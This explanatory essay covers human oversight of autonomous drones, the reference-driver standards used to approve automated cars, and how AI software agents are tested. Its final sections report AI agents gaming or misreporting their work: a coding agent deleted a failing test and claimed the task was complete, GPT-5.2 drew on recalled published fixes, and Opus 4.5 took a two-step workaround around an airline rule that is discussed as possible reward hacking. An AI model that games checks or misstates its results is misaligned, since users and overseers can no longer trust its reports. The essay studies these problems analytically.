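A 15 per cent chance of error may seem to favour leaving the agent alone, since it is probably right. But the two possible mistakes can have very different costs. Let *q* be the probability that the surprising action is an error, *L* the loss if the operator lets an error continue, and *c* the loss if the operator overrides a correct action. Overriding has the lower expected cost when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which is the same as

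*L*/*c* > (1 − *q*)/*q*

The right-hand side is 5.5 when *q* is 15 per cent and roughly 55 when *q* is 2 per cent. If every error led to a collision, the operator should override in both cases, because a collision is far more than 55 times as bad as a needless turn on a test flight. This holds in the second case even though the drone's action would be correct 98 times out of 100.

Most errors do not end in collisions. If one error in a hundred would, a collision has to be about 550 or 5,500 times as bad as a needless override to justify stepping in. The operator should probably still override when the drone is close to a crewed aircraft, but it makes more sense to wait and see what the agent is doing over empty desert, where there is nothing to hit.

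In combat, overriding the drone can be as dangerous as leaving it alone. Search points out that an autonomous wingman may save a fighter pilot's life by distracting an opponent, but may also collide with a friendly aircraft. If those two losses are equally bad, the operator should override the agent only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the operator should therefore allow the same surprising turn that a test pilot should have stopped.

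All this assumes that the override is safe and arrives in time. On the test flight, the Search command had a heading the team had already planned, but an operator in combat may have no equally safe command ready.

### A manual for supervising agents

Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft flown by an agent, whoever built it. The Air Force already has manuals organised around a mission instead of an aircraft, such as flight testing or evacuating patients by air. A shared manual would give operators common terms for diagnosing a behaviour like the shortcut on patrol. Search says that such a behaviour would currently go uncorrected unless someone changed Air Force-level rules or amended the aircraft's own manual. Search rejects telling operators to "expect the unexpected" because the advice is too vague to use.

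The manual would first classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A human pilot with 20 years of experience supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2 stealth bomber's mission. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support task in an area of another shape. Search therefore calls for categories that can apply to many missions, such as avoiding an airspace boundary or timing a weapon release. Before a flight, the operator would compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training.

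Operators would also have a "heatmap" showing how reliable the agent had been at each task under different conditions in simulation, which would provide the error rates needed for the calculation above. The Department of Defense already lists task-based certification and quantified risk among its methods for testers, so Search partly proposes giving operators the same kind of information.

Filling in a heatmap would take a lot of work. By the 3/*n* bound, a tester needs about 3,000 decisions without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent for one task in one set of conditions. Somebody also has to decide which simulated decisions were errors. A computer can check whether the aircraft stayed inside the boundary, but it couldn't mark the patrol shortcut right or wrong without information about the patrol's purpose.

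Reliability in simulation also does not guarantee reliability in flight. Search warns that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still fail because of a bug in the latest software update, and that sensors may give worse data on a real mission. Lockheed Martin's engineers faced the sensor problem in 2024, when AI agents flew two L-29 jets against simulated opponents. Miguel Morales, one of the engineers, told Aerospace Testing International that the agents had to rely on sensor data that could contain errors or noise. His colleague Gabe Beard said that confidence in simulation matters because live tests cannot cover every real use, such as destroying a bridge.

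The common software design allows Collins and Shield AI to supply different agents, and one may handle an irregular patrol area much better than the other. A shared manual could list the same tasks for both, but it would need a separate heatmap for each agent and probably for each major update.

Finally, Search proposes counting the operator's free attention as one of the agent's inputs. A person landing a drone with a joystick can control only one, while a person managing patrols in fixed areas might control hundreds. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a command only once every five minutes. Search wants the manual to rate a task as harder when the agent needs commands more often than the operator can give them.

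Suppose an agent makes a decision every ten seconds and 1 per cent of its decisions are errors. If the operator checks every 30 seconds, there is a 3 per cent chance of at least one error between checks. If the operator checks every five minutes, the agent makes 30 decisions in between, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 26%

This treats errors as independent. Real errors would probably cluster, because whatever confused the agent once is likely to still be there ten seconds later.

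Surprises also take up the operator's attention. With 585 surprises in 10,000 decisions, this agent would surprise its operator about once every three minutes. Twelve such agents would do so every 14 seconds, which leaves no time to judge each surprise. Making the agents more accurate would hardly help, because there would still be about 509 surprises at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The operator needs agents whose correct actions are easier to recognise, or some way to tell which surprises matter.

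Better communication might help with both. In the last of Lockheed's 2024 trials, a battle manager in a third jet used a touchscreen to tell each agent which opponent to attack. The engineers deliberately allowed only single commands, and Beard described the way humans send commands to AI as "currently crawling".

### The case for predictable behaviour

Andrew van Timmeren, who leads work on autonomous air power at Anduril, accepts that agents can find solutions people have missed. But in Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*, van Timmeren says that they should not try novel solutions in airspace that the FAA controls. An aircraft approaching an airport follows a set route, and its AI should not change altitude on its own initiative, because the procedures protect everyone nearby.

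This is a stronger objection than the discomfort of test pilots, because other people have planned around the procedure. In controlled airspace, an action can be wrong simply because they didn't expect it. Suppose an agent on approach climbs 500 feet to avoid rough air. The climb might be an improvement if the aircraft were alone, but a controller may have put another aircraft at that altitude, assuming the first would stay on its route.

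The same applies to some extent within a combat formation. Lieutenant-Colonel David Dunwoody of the Canadian Armed Forces, who once flew on patrol aircraft, told the same panel that a crew with new members needed a few flights before everyone could predict how the others would respond. Crews learn this by practising together, without having to follow a script. A fighter pilot could learn to predict an agent's behaviour in the same way, as long as software updates did not keep changing it.

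Lieutenant-Colonel Taylor Wilson, who commands an Air Force flight test squadron, expects familiar tactical rules of thumb to fail quickly against new threats, in situations no human has seen before. An agent limited to actions its operator would have predicted would then fail along with the operator.

Search and van Timmeren are mostly talking about different parts of a flight, so both can be right, but one aircraft has to fly all of those parts. Search expects that an agent could one day control the aircraft from engine start until its return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons. That agent would have to follow procedures strictly on the way to a combat area, improvise once it got there, and recognise when to switch between the two.

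Van Timmeren also proposes filtering out any of the agent's suggestions that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state. Like the safety trips on the X-62A, the filter could not screen out manoeuvres that were safe but a bad idea. Van Timmeren adds that many testers are uneasy when an aircraft behaves in unfamiliar ways, and that reviewers currently rate the airworthiness risk of almost any such uncrewed aircraft as high.

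### What the policy on autonomous weapons requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack as its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from its operator. The department must also be able to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour.

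The policy requires a system to function as anticipated, but it does not say that operators must anticipate every movement. A commander can anticipate that an aircraft will patrol an area, stay out of a closed corner and return with enough fuel, without knowing its route. "Unintended" is also narrower than "unexpected". The shortcut could be called unintended if the operator had ordered a patrol along the boundary, but not if the order was to watch the whole area. The same directive requires testing to include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, so some surprises were evidently expected.

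Most of these rules concern attacks and are little help when the aircraft turns unexpectedly. The directive excludes unarmed aircraft. Search considers collaborative combat aircraft technically within the directive's scope, but opposes amending it to cover the agent manual's subject, because detailed limits on parts of a system do not belong in such a document.

The directive matters a great deal once the aircraft carry weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if none of their modes is meant to be autonomous.

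The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the aircraft will not employ weapons autonomously and that only a human operator can decide to release one. That appears to make them semi-autonomous weapons under the directive, however freely their agents choose a route. In the same announcement, General Dale White says that the aircraft can carry out the steps of firing autonomously within limits the pilot has set. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

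Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend more on policy than on the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can operate fully autonomously. Testers of such a weapon would have to consider what it might do in the mode policy forbids as well as the one operators are meant to use.

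The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026 and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. An agent that took the patrol shortcut could meet both definitions, provided someone had specified what the patrol required.

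## The careful human driver as the standard for automated cars

Unlike a supervisor who can override a drone's odd turn as it happens, regulators have to decide in advance whether an automated car may use public roads. They usually ask what a competent and careful human driver would have achieved in the same situation. If that driver would have avoided a collision, the automated car must avoid it too.

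To apply this standard, engineers use a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a careful human driver. They simulate a traffic situation once with the automated car and once with the model in its place. If the automated car crashes and the model does not, the collision counts as preventable and the car fails the test. If the model crashes too, the collision counts as unpreventable.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains two of these models. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car within its lane on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The speed limit for these systems was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. The regulation forbids any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and testers can use the two models as guidance on which collisions are preventable.

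### A cut-in at 10 metres per second

The simpler model has fixed delays and can only brake. In a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves over in front, it responds in four steps:

1. It notices the other car once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
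4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

It brakes only if the two cars would otherwise collide in less than two seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other car at a steady 20, so the closing speed is 10. In the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. At full braking, the model then needs a further

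7.7² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.9 metres

The total is about 21 metres, measured from the moment the other car drifts beyond its normal wandering. If the gap at that moment is 25 metres, the model avoids the collision with 4 metres to spare, so the automated car must avoid it too. If the gap is 18 metres, the model hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6.7 metres per second, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

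"Unpreventable" here means that a human driver could not have prevented the collision. An automated car that began braking after half a second would need only 14.5 metres, and the regulation states that automated systems may prevent some collisions that humans could not.

The regulation also has a separate, binding rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if the time left before impact is greater than

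*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed. This corresponds to a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. But the rule measures the gap later than the model does, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The other car must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

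Because they measure at different moments, the rule and the model can disagree. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.9 metres wide, the other car moves about 0.7 metres sideways between the two moments:

| Sideways speed of the other car | Gap when it drifts | Gap when it crosses the line, without braking | Driver model | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 20 m | 12.8 m | Unpreventable | System must avoid it |
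| 0.5 m/s | 22 m | 7.5 m | Preventable | Does not apply |

The rule requires more than the model driver could achieve in a sharp cut-in. But in a slow cut-in, a system could satisfy the rule and still hit a car that the model driver would have avoided, so a tester should check the system against both the rule and the model driver.

### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for the values in the fixed-delay model. They tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers replaced the driver's braking with each model's response in simulation. With no response,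 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

The fixed-delay model responded in 34 of the events. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second, and it crashed in three. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model takes just as long to react to a sharp swerve as to a gentle drift, whereas people probably react faster when the danger is more urgent.

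The other model in the regulation anticipates collisions and brakes in proportion to the risk. It avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, and in one of them it braked for a car two lanes away.

If the driver model brakes too late, the test passes automated cars that crash where ordinary people would not. The test can also fail a car for a collision no human would have prevented if the model brakes too early, having already slowed down for a small drift that a sensible driver would have ignored.

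The drivers who outperformed the fixed-delay model were probably not especially careful, which counts against the model. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the sample drove no more safely than average. However, the study included only drivers who had avoided a crash. This gives the humans some advantage, though probably a small one, since only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes.

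*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with the probability that a skilled and attentive driver could not have avoided the collision. This probability is more informative for borderline cases, but it still depends strongly on the tester's choice of driver model.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has its own reference driver model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe a driver who is always attentive and say that no such driver exists in the human population.

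NIEON's response time depends on the situation. Engineers mark when something surprising first happens and when the need to act has become clear, and the model predicts the response time from the interval between them. In a sharp cut-in, this interval is short, so the model responds sooner. It also brakes harder than the UN's fixed-delay model, reaching 8.3 m/s² in less than 0.3 seconds, and it can swerve. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it needs about 7.4 metres from the start of braking, compared with 9.5 metres for the UN model.

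*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can make the standard stricter or more lenient by shifting all the response times, much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. Waymo says it bases this choice on the lowest level of risk it considers acceptable. The shift therefore serves much the same purpose as the penalty for an alert in ACAS X.

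Scanlon and colleagues used the model to replay fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use its work, reconstructed 91 crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. After excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads, the researchers had 72 crashes left. In simulation, they replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's software, and in some crashes they replaced each driver in turn.

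When the software replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, for example by running a red light, it never created the conflict. In 39 cases, it replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 20 of these collisions without any urgent manoeuvre. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, and nothing it did could have helped.

The remaining 16 cases needed hard braking or steering, and the researchers ran NIEON on these too:

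| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to react before the impact. Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded earlier.

This is encouraging, but the difference in collisions comes from only two cases. If the two drivers were equally good, both cases would still favour Waymo one time in four. The injury figures are stronger evidence, because Waymo's software had the lower estimated risk in all six cases where either driver crashed. However, those estimates came from Waymo's own simulator, and the streets of one city do not represent all the roads an automated car might drive on.

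The comparison also begins only after a conflict has started, when NIEON takes over at whatever speed and position Waymo's software had chosen. In one case, NIEON did slightly worse than the human driver in the original crash, because the human had been driving just under the speed limit and Waymo's software drove at the limit.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a collision in Santa Monica where this limitation could matter. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A model of a human driver that starts at 17 mph could show whether an attentive human would have braked sooner, but not whether a careful one would already have been driving more slowly.

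### Conduct that causes no collision

An automated car could pass every cut-in test by braking hard whenever a neighbouring car drifted slightly, because the reference driver model is used only to judge whether the car avoids the collision in front. Its passengers would hate this, and the driver behind might run into it.

Regulation No. 157 therefore has separate rules about conduct. Some can be checked by measurement. During an ordinary lane change, for instance, an automated car must not make an approaching car slow down at more than 3 m/s². Others require judgement, such as the rule that a lane change must be "predictable and manageable" for other road users.

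Overall crash rates do not settle questions of conduct either, because a fleet can have a much better crash record than human drivers and still do things that no careful driver would do. They are, however, the best evidence of whether automated cars are safer in practice. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study which found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human-driven vehicles in the same cities, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the comparison took careful adjustment because human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause significant damage, while companies report under different rules.

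### The Cruise pull-over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise, which published their report in January 2024. They found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic, as it was designed to do. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not recognise them as part of a person or keep track of them.

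Pulling over was wrong here because a person was under the car, although it is often right after a minor side impact, since stopping in the lane may cause another crash. In the terms used by Sparrow and colleagues, the fault began in perception, and the choice of action followed from it. But the design also allowed the car to move off without having located the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

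A test that compares the system with a reference driver model only up to the first impact would miss this failure. If the model driver had also hit the pedestrian, the test would have classed the collision as unpreventable and ended before the dragging began. Regulation No. 157, which did not apply to Cruise, partly addresses this problem. It requires a system to respond to a collision according to national traffic rules, for example by stopping, if a competent and careful driver could be expected to recognise that a collision had happened. To test this, an engineer has to keep the simulation running after the impact and include a person on the road.

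### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an evaluation of how Waymo's cars behave around these buses. The evaluation followed a media report of a Waymo car passing one in Atlanta, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

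Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December 2025 to correct a defect that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the bus was still displaying its signals. The recall consisted of a software update, which Waymo said it had completed in November.

The cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

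Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. An automated car that drove like the average driver on that street would therefore have broken the law, which is one reason regulators specify a careful driver instead of an average one. None of the six vehicles crashed, so a test that counted only collisions would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

The Waymo car also failed differently from the human drivers. It had already stopped, then moved off because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. An attentive driver at the wheel would have seen the flashing lights and not needed to ask. Tests that always gave the software a correct answer would not have revealed the problem, so the system under test has to include the remote assistant.

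On 25 March, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to check whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

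The update clearly did not solve the problem, but it may still have had some effect. The 2025–26 school year began about three months before the update, and about nine months of term followed it before NHTSA opened its query. If incidents had continued at the same rate, three-quarters would have come after the update. If the update had halved the rate, 60 per cent still would have. The number of Waymo cars on the road may also have changed, and some later incidents may have had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote assistants.

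St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports counts from schools of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, along with Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citations since March. The lack of citations may reflect an improvement, but a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. To measure the effect of the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed, both before and after it.

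### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new regulation is number 185, according to the final edits listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A parallel Global Technical Regulation covers the same subject.

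The draft of the parallel rules still uses a human driver as the standard. It requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News (2026) describes the requirement as matching or exceeding a competent human driver.

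The new rules apply this standard to the whole task of driving instead of a few motorway manoeuvres. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and tests on real roads as the required types of evidence. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, and must keep monitoring and reporting on their cars after they go on sale.

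A safety case can address questions for which nobody has a formula, such as what a car should do after hitting someone. But regulators then have to judge whether the manufacturer's idea of a careful driver is convincing. If a manufacturer used NIEON as evidence, for example, a regulator would have to decide whether NIEON's response times were strict enough. The monitoring requirement also matters, because schools and the media reported cars passing school buses when the cars were already in service.

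### Judging the results of tests

A test can give the wrong verdict even when everyone agrees on the standard. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn of two such errors: false rejection, when a car fails for a collision it could not have avoided, and false acceptance, when a car passes a test so easy that passing means little.

Many methods that look for dangerous situations produce false rejections because they do not check what the car can physically do. In the earlier cut-in, a car that began braking at 7.6 m/s² the instant the other car drifted would still need 6.6 metres to avoid a collision. If a simulator places the other car 5 metres ahead and braking is the only option, the collision is unavoidable and cannot be used to judge the software.

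Li and colleagues base the limit for a fair test on what the vehicle can do, whereas a reference driver model bases it on what a human could do. The two limits lead to different verdicts on the same cut-in when the gap is between about 7 and 21 metres. The human model cannot avoid those collisions, but a machine that reacts quickly enough could avoid many of them. Under the human standard, none of them counts as a failure by the machine, which is hard to justify if the machine reacts faster than a human and somebody's safety depends on it.

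They illustrate false acceptance with a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through. The car passes the test whether or not it detected the light. They recommend tests that the car can pass only by changing its behaviour in a specific, observable way.

They also question two assumptions that testers often make. The first, which they call rationality, is that if a car passes a hard test, it will pass easier ones. A rational autopilot that avoids the cut-in at 21 metres will also avoid it at 30. The underwater vehicle at Keyport violated this assumption when it stayed out of a no-go area close to its waypoint but entered one slightly further away.

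The other assumption, determinacy, is that if a car completes a manoeuvre successfully, it would also succeed when restarted from any point along the way. Suppose a car brakes smoothly from a gap of 30 metres, and the tester restarts the simulation from the moment the gap was 20 metres, with the same speeds and positions. A determinate autopilot should again avoid the collision. If it does not, the tester cannot assume that the first test covers the 20-metre situation.

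Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots, and most of them lacked these properties. When an autopilot lacks them, passing the hardest preventable cut-in does not show that it can handle easier ones, so the tester would have to check those separately. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees about essential autopilot properties, and recommend that developers design for rationality and determinacy from the start.

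## AI software agents whose solutions the test did not foresee

Most road situations have only a few sensible responses, so regulators can judge an automated car against a careful driver. An AI software agent that answers customers or repairs programs can finish a task in many more ways, and testers usually judge it by the result.

An AI software agent is a language model, a program that generates text, connected to tools that turn some of that text into actions. It reads a task, chooses an action such as looking up a booking, reads the result and chooses the next action. To test it, engineers build a simulated workplace with a database, tools and a written policy that the agent must follow. A second language model often plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with what it should contain.

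This check takes few resources to run, gives the same verdict every time, and doesn't penalise an agent for reaching the expected result in an unusual way. But someone has to decide in advance what that result should be.

### The airline ticket

Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a task from τ²-bench, a common test of AI agents. The model acts as a service agent for an airline. A distressed customer with a basic economy booking wants to fly two days later. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the expected answer is to refuse.

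Opus 4.5 searched the policy for other options and found that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It reasoned that it could first upgrade the customer to a better cabin and then change the flights, because the booking would no longer be basic economy. It noted that this would cost the customer more. The check marked its solution as a failure.

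If a check looks only at the final booking, it gives these verdicts:

| What the agent does | Final cabin | Final flights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and explains the rule | Basic economy | Original | Pass |
| Refuses and invents a reason | Basic economy | Original | Pass |
| Changes the flights in breach of the rule | Basic economy | Two days later | Fail |
| Upgrades the cabin, then changes the flights | Economy | Two days later | Fail |

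The check does not distinguish the upgrade from openly breaking the rule, or a lie to the customer from an honest refusal.

There is a good case that the model was right. Each step followed the airline's rules, the customer got the new flights, and the airline was paid for an upgrade. A human agent who knew the fare rules well might have suggested the same thing. Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)".

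The argument against the agent's solution starts from the words "without changing the flights". These words may only describe what a cabin change is, or they may set a condition that a basic economy customer can change cabin only if the flights stay the same. If they set a condition, splitting the change into two steps evades the rule.

The airline may also have a commercial reason to object. Suppose basic economy costs $100, economy costs $150, and a traveller has a one in five chance of needing to change flights. A traveller who wants flexibility has to pay $150 if basic economy bookings cannot be changed. With the upgrade route open, the same traveller can buy the basic ticket and pay the extra $50 only if plans change, which costs $110 on average. The airline loses an average of $40 on each traveller who does this, but gains $50 from each customer who would otherwise have accepted a refusal.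 It might tolerate the route while few people know about it, then close it once a software agent offers it to everyone.

Anthropic sells the model and had a reason to present the episode favourably, but its announcement acknowledges that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Reward hacking is when a model exploits rules or objectives in ways nobody intended. The technology news site The Decoder calls the solution a "two-step workaround".

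On the policy as written, the model's answer seems defensible, and the check should not have counted it as a plain breach. The airline is fictional, so nobody can say whether it would have approved. A tester could learn more by adding a sentence to the policy, for example that a booking sold as basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade. If the model then refused, that would suggest it had been following the rules as it understood them, but if it looked for a third route, an airline would have more reason to worry.

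### How often checks reject correct work

Programming tests give a better idea of how common such mistakes are than a single case about an airline ticket, because engineers can examine hundreds of tasks and decide whether each check is fair.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in a real open-source program and must change the code to fix it. Tests the model has not seen then check the change. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to go with their own fix. OpenAI created this set of 500 tasks in 2024 after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to weed out unfair ones.

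The best score later rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks:

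| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on one way of writing the repair | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions |
| The tests check for something the description leaves out | 18.8% | The description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other problems | 5.1% | – |

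In the first example, a model could repair the program perfectly, give its function another name and fail.

The 59.4 per cent is a share of tasks, not of correct solutions, and it covers only tasks that o3 had struggled with. Those 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the full set. If no model could pass them and all the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, only slightly above the 80.9 per cent that the best model had reached. Faulty tests may therefore account for many of the models' remaining failures.

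OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and their count was 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

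Careful reviewers checked SWE-bench Verified before its release but missed these flaws. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to how the tests were written. A developer who has just repaired a program writes tests to confirm that particular repair, and has no reason to consider how someone else might solve the same problem.

### Passing the check without doing the job

Tests can also be too lenient. Some in SWE-Bench Pro cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair can pass. The AI investigators found this flaw in 4.1 per cent of the tasks, while it was the human engineers' most common complaint in 9.4 per cent.

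An agent can also pass a test by drawing on a published solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the program's later release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The copied code may be correct, but it does not show that the model can solve a problem that has no published solution.

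An agent can also change the test itself. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In about 2 per cent of them, the agent seriously misrepresented how well it had done. One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. When it could not get one of them to work, it deleted that test and announced that the conversion was complete, although its private reasoning mentioned the deletion.

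Anyone who ran the remaining tests would have seen no failure, because the failing test was gone. The 2 per cent covers all kinds of overstated success, not only deleted tests. The sessions came from one public collection and Transluce's own work, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But these were real jobs, and a user who trusted the agent's summary would have believed the work was finished.

Testers can prevent this particular trick by keeping the tests where the agent cannot see or edit them, as SWE-bench does. But then the agent cannot find out that the tests require a function with a specific name.

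Errors in the two directions can cancel out and make a bad test look accurate. Suppose an agent really solves 70 out of 100 tasks, and the test rejects 10 per cent of correct solutions and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones. It rejects 7 of the 70 correct solutions and accepts 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so the agent scores 69, only one point too low, although 13 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. A developer choosing between models might not notice, but one who used the verdicts to train the next model would reward 6 bad solutions and discourage 7 good ones.

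### Audits in invented situations

A fixed set of tasks covers only the situations that somebody thought to write down. To look further before they release a model, developers use automated audits, which are the nearest thing an AI agent has to a pre-flight simulation. Anthropic has an open-source tool for this called Petri. An audit works roughly as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example that an agent doing a company's accounts discovers hidden losses.
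2. A language model called the auditor turns the instruction into a scene. It plays the people involved, makes up the results of the agent's actions and adapts to whatever the agent does.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception.
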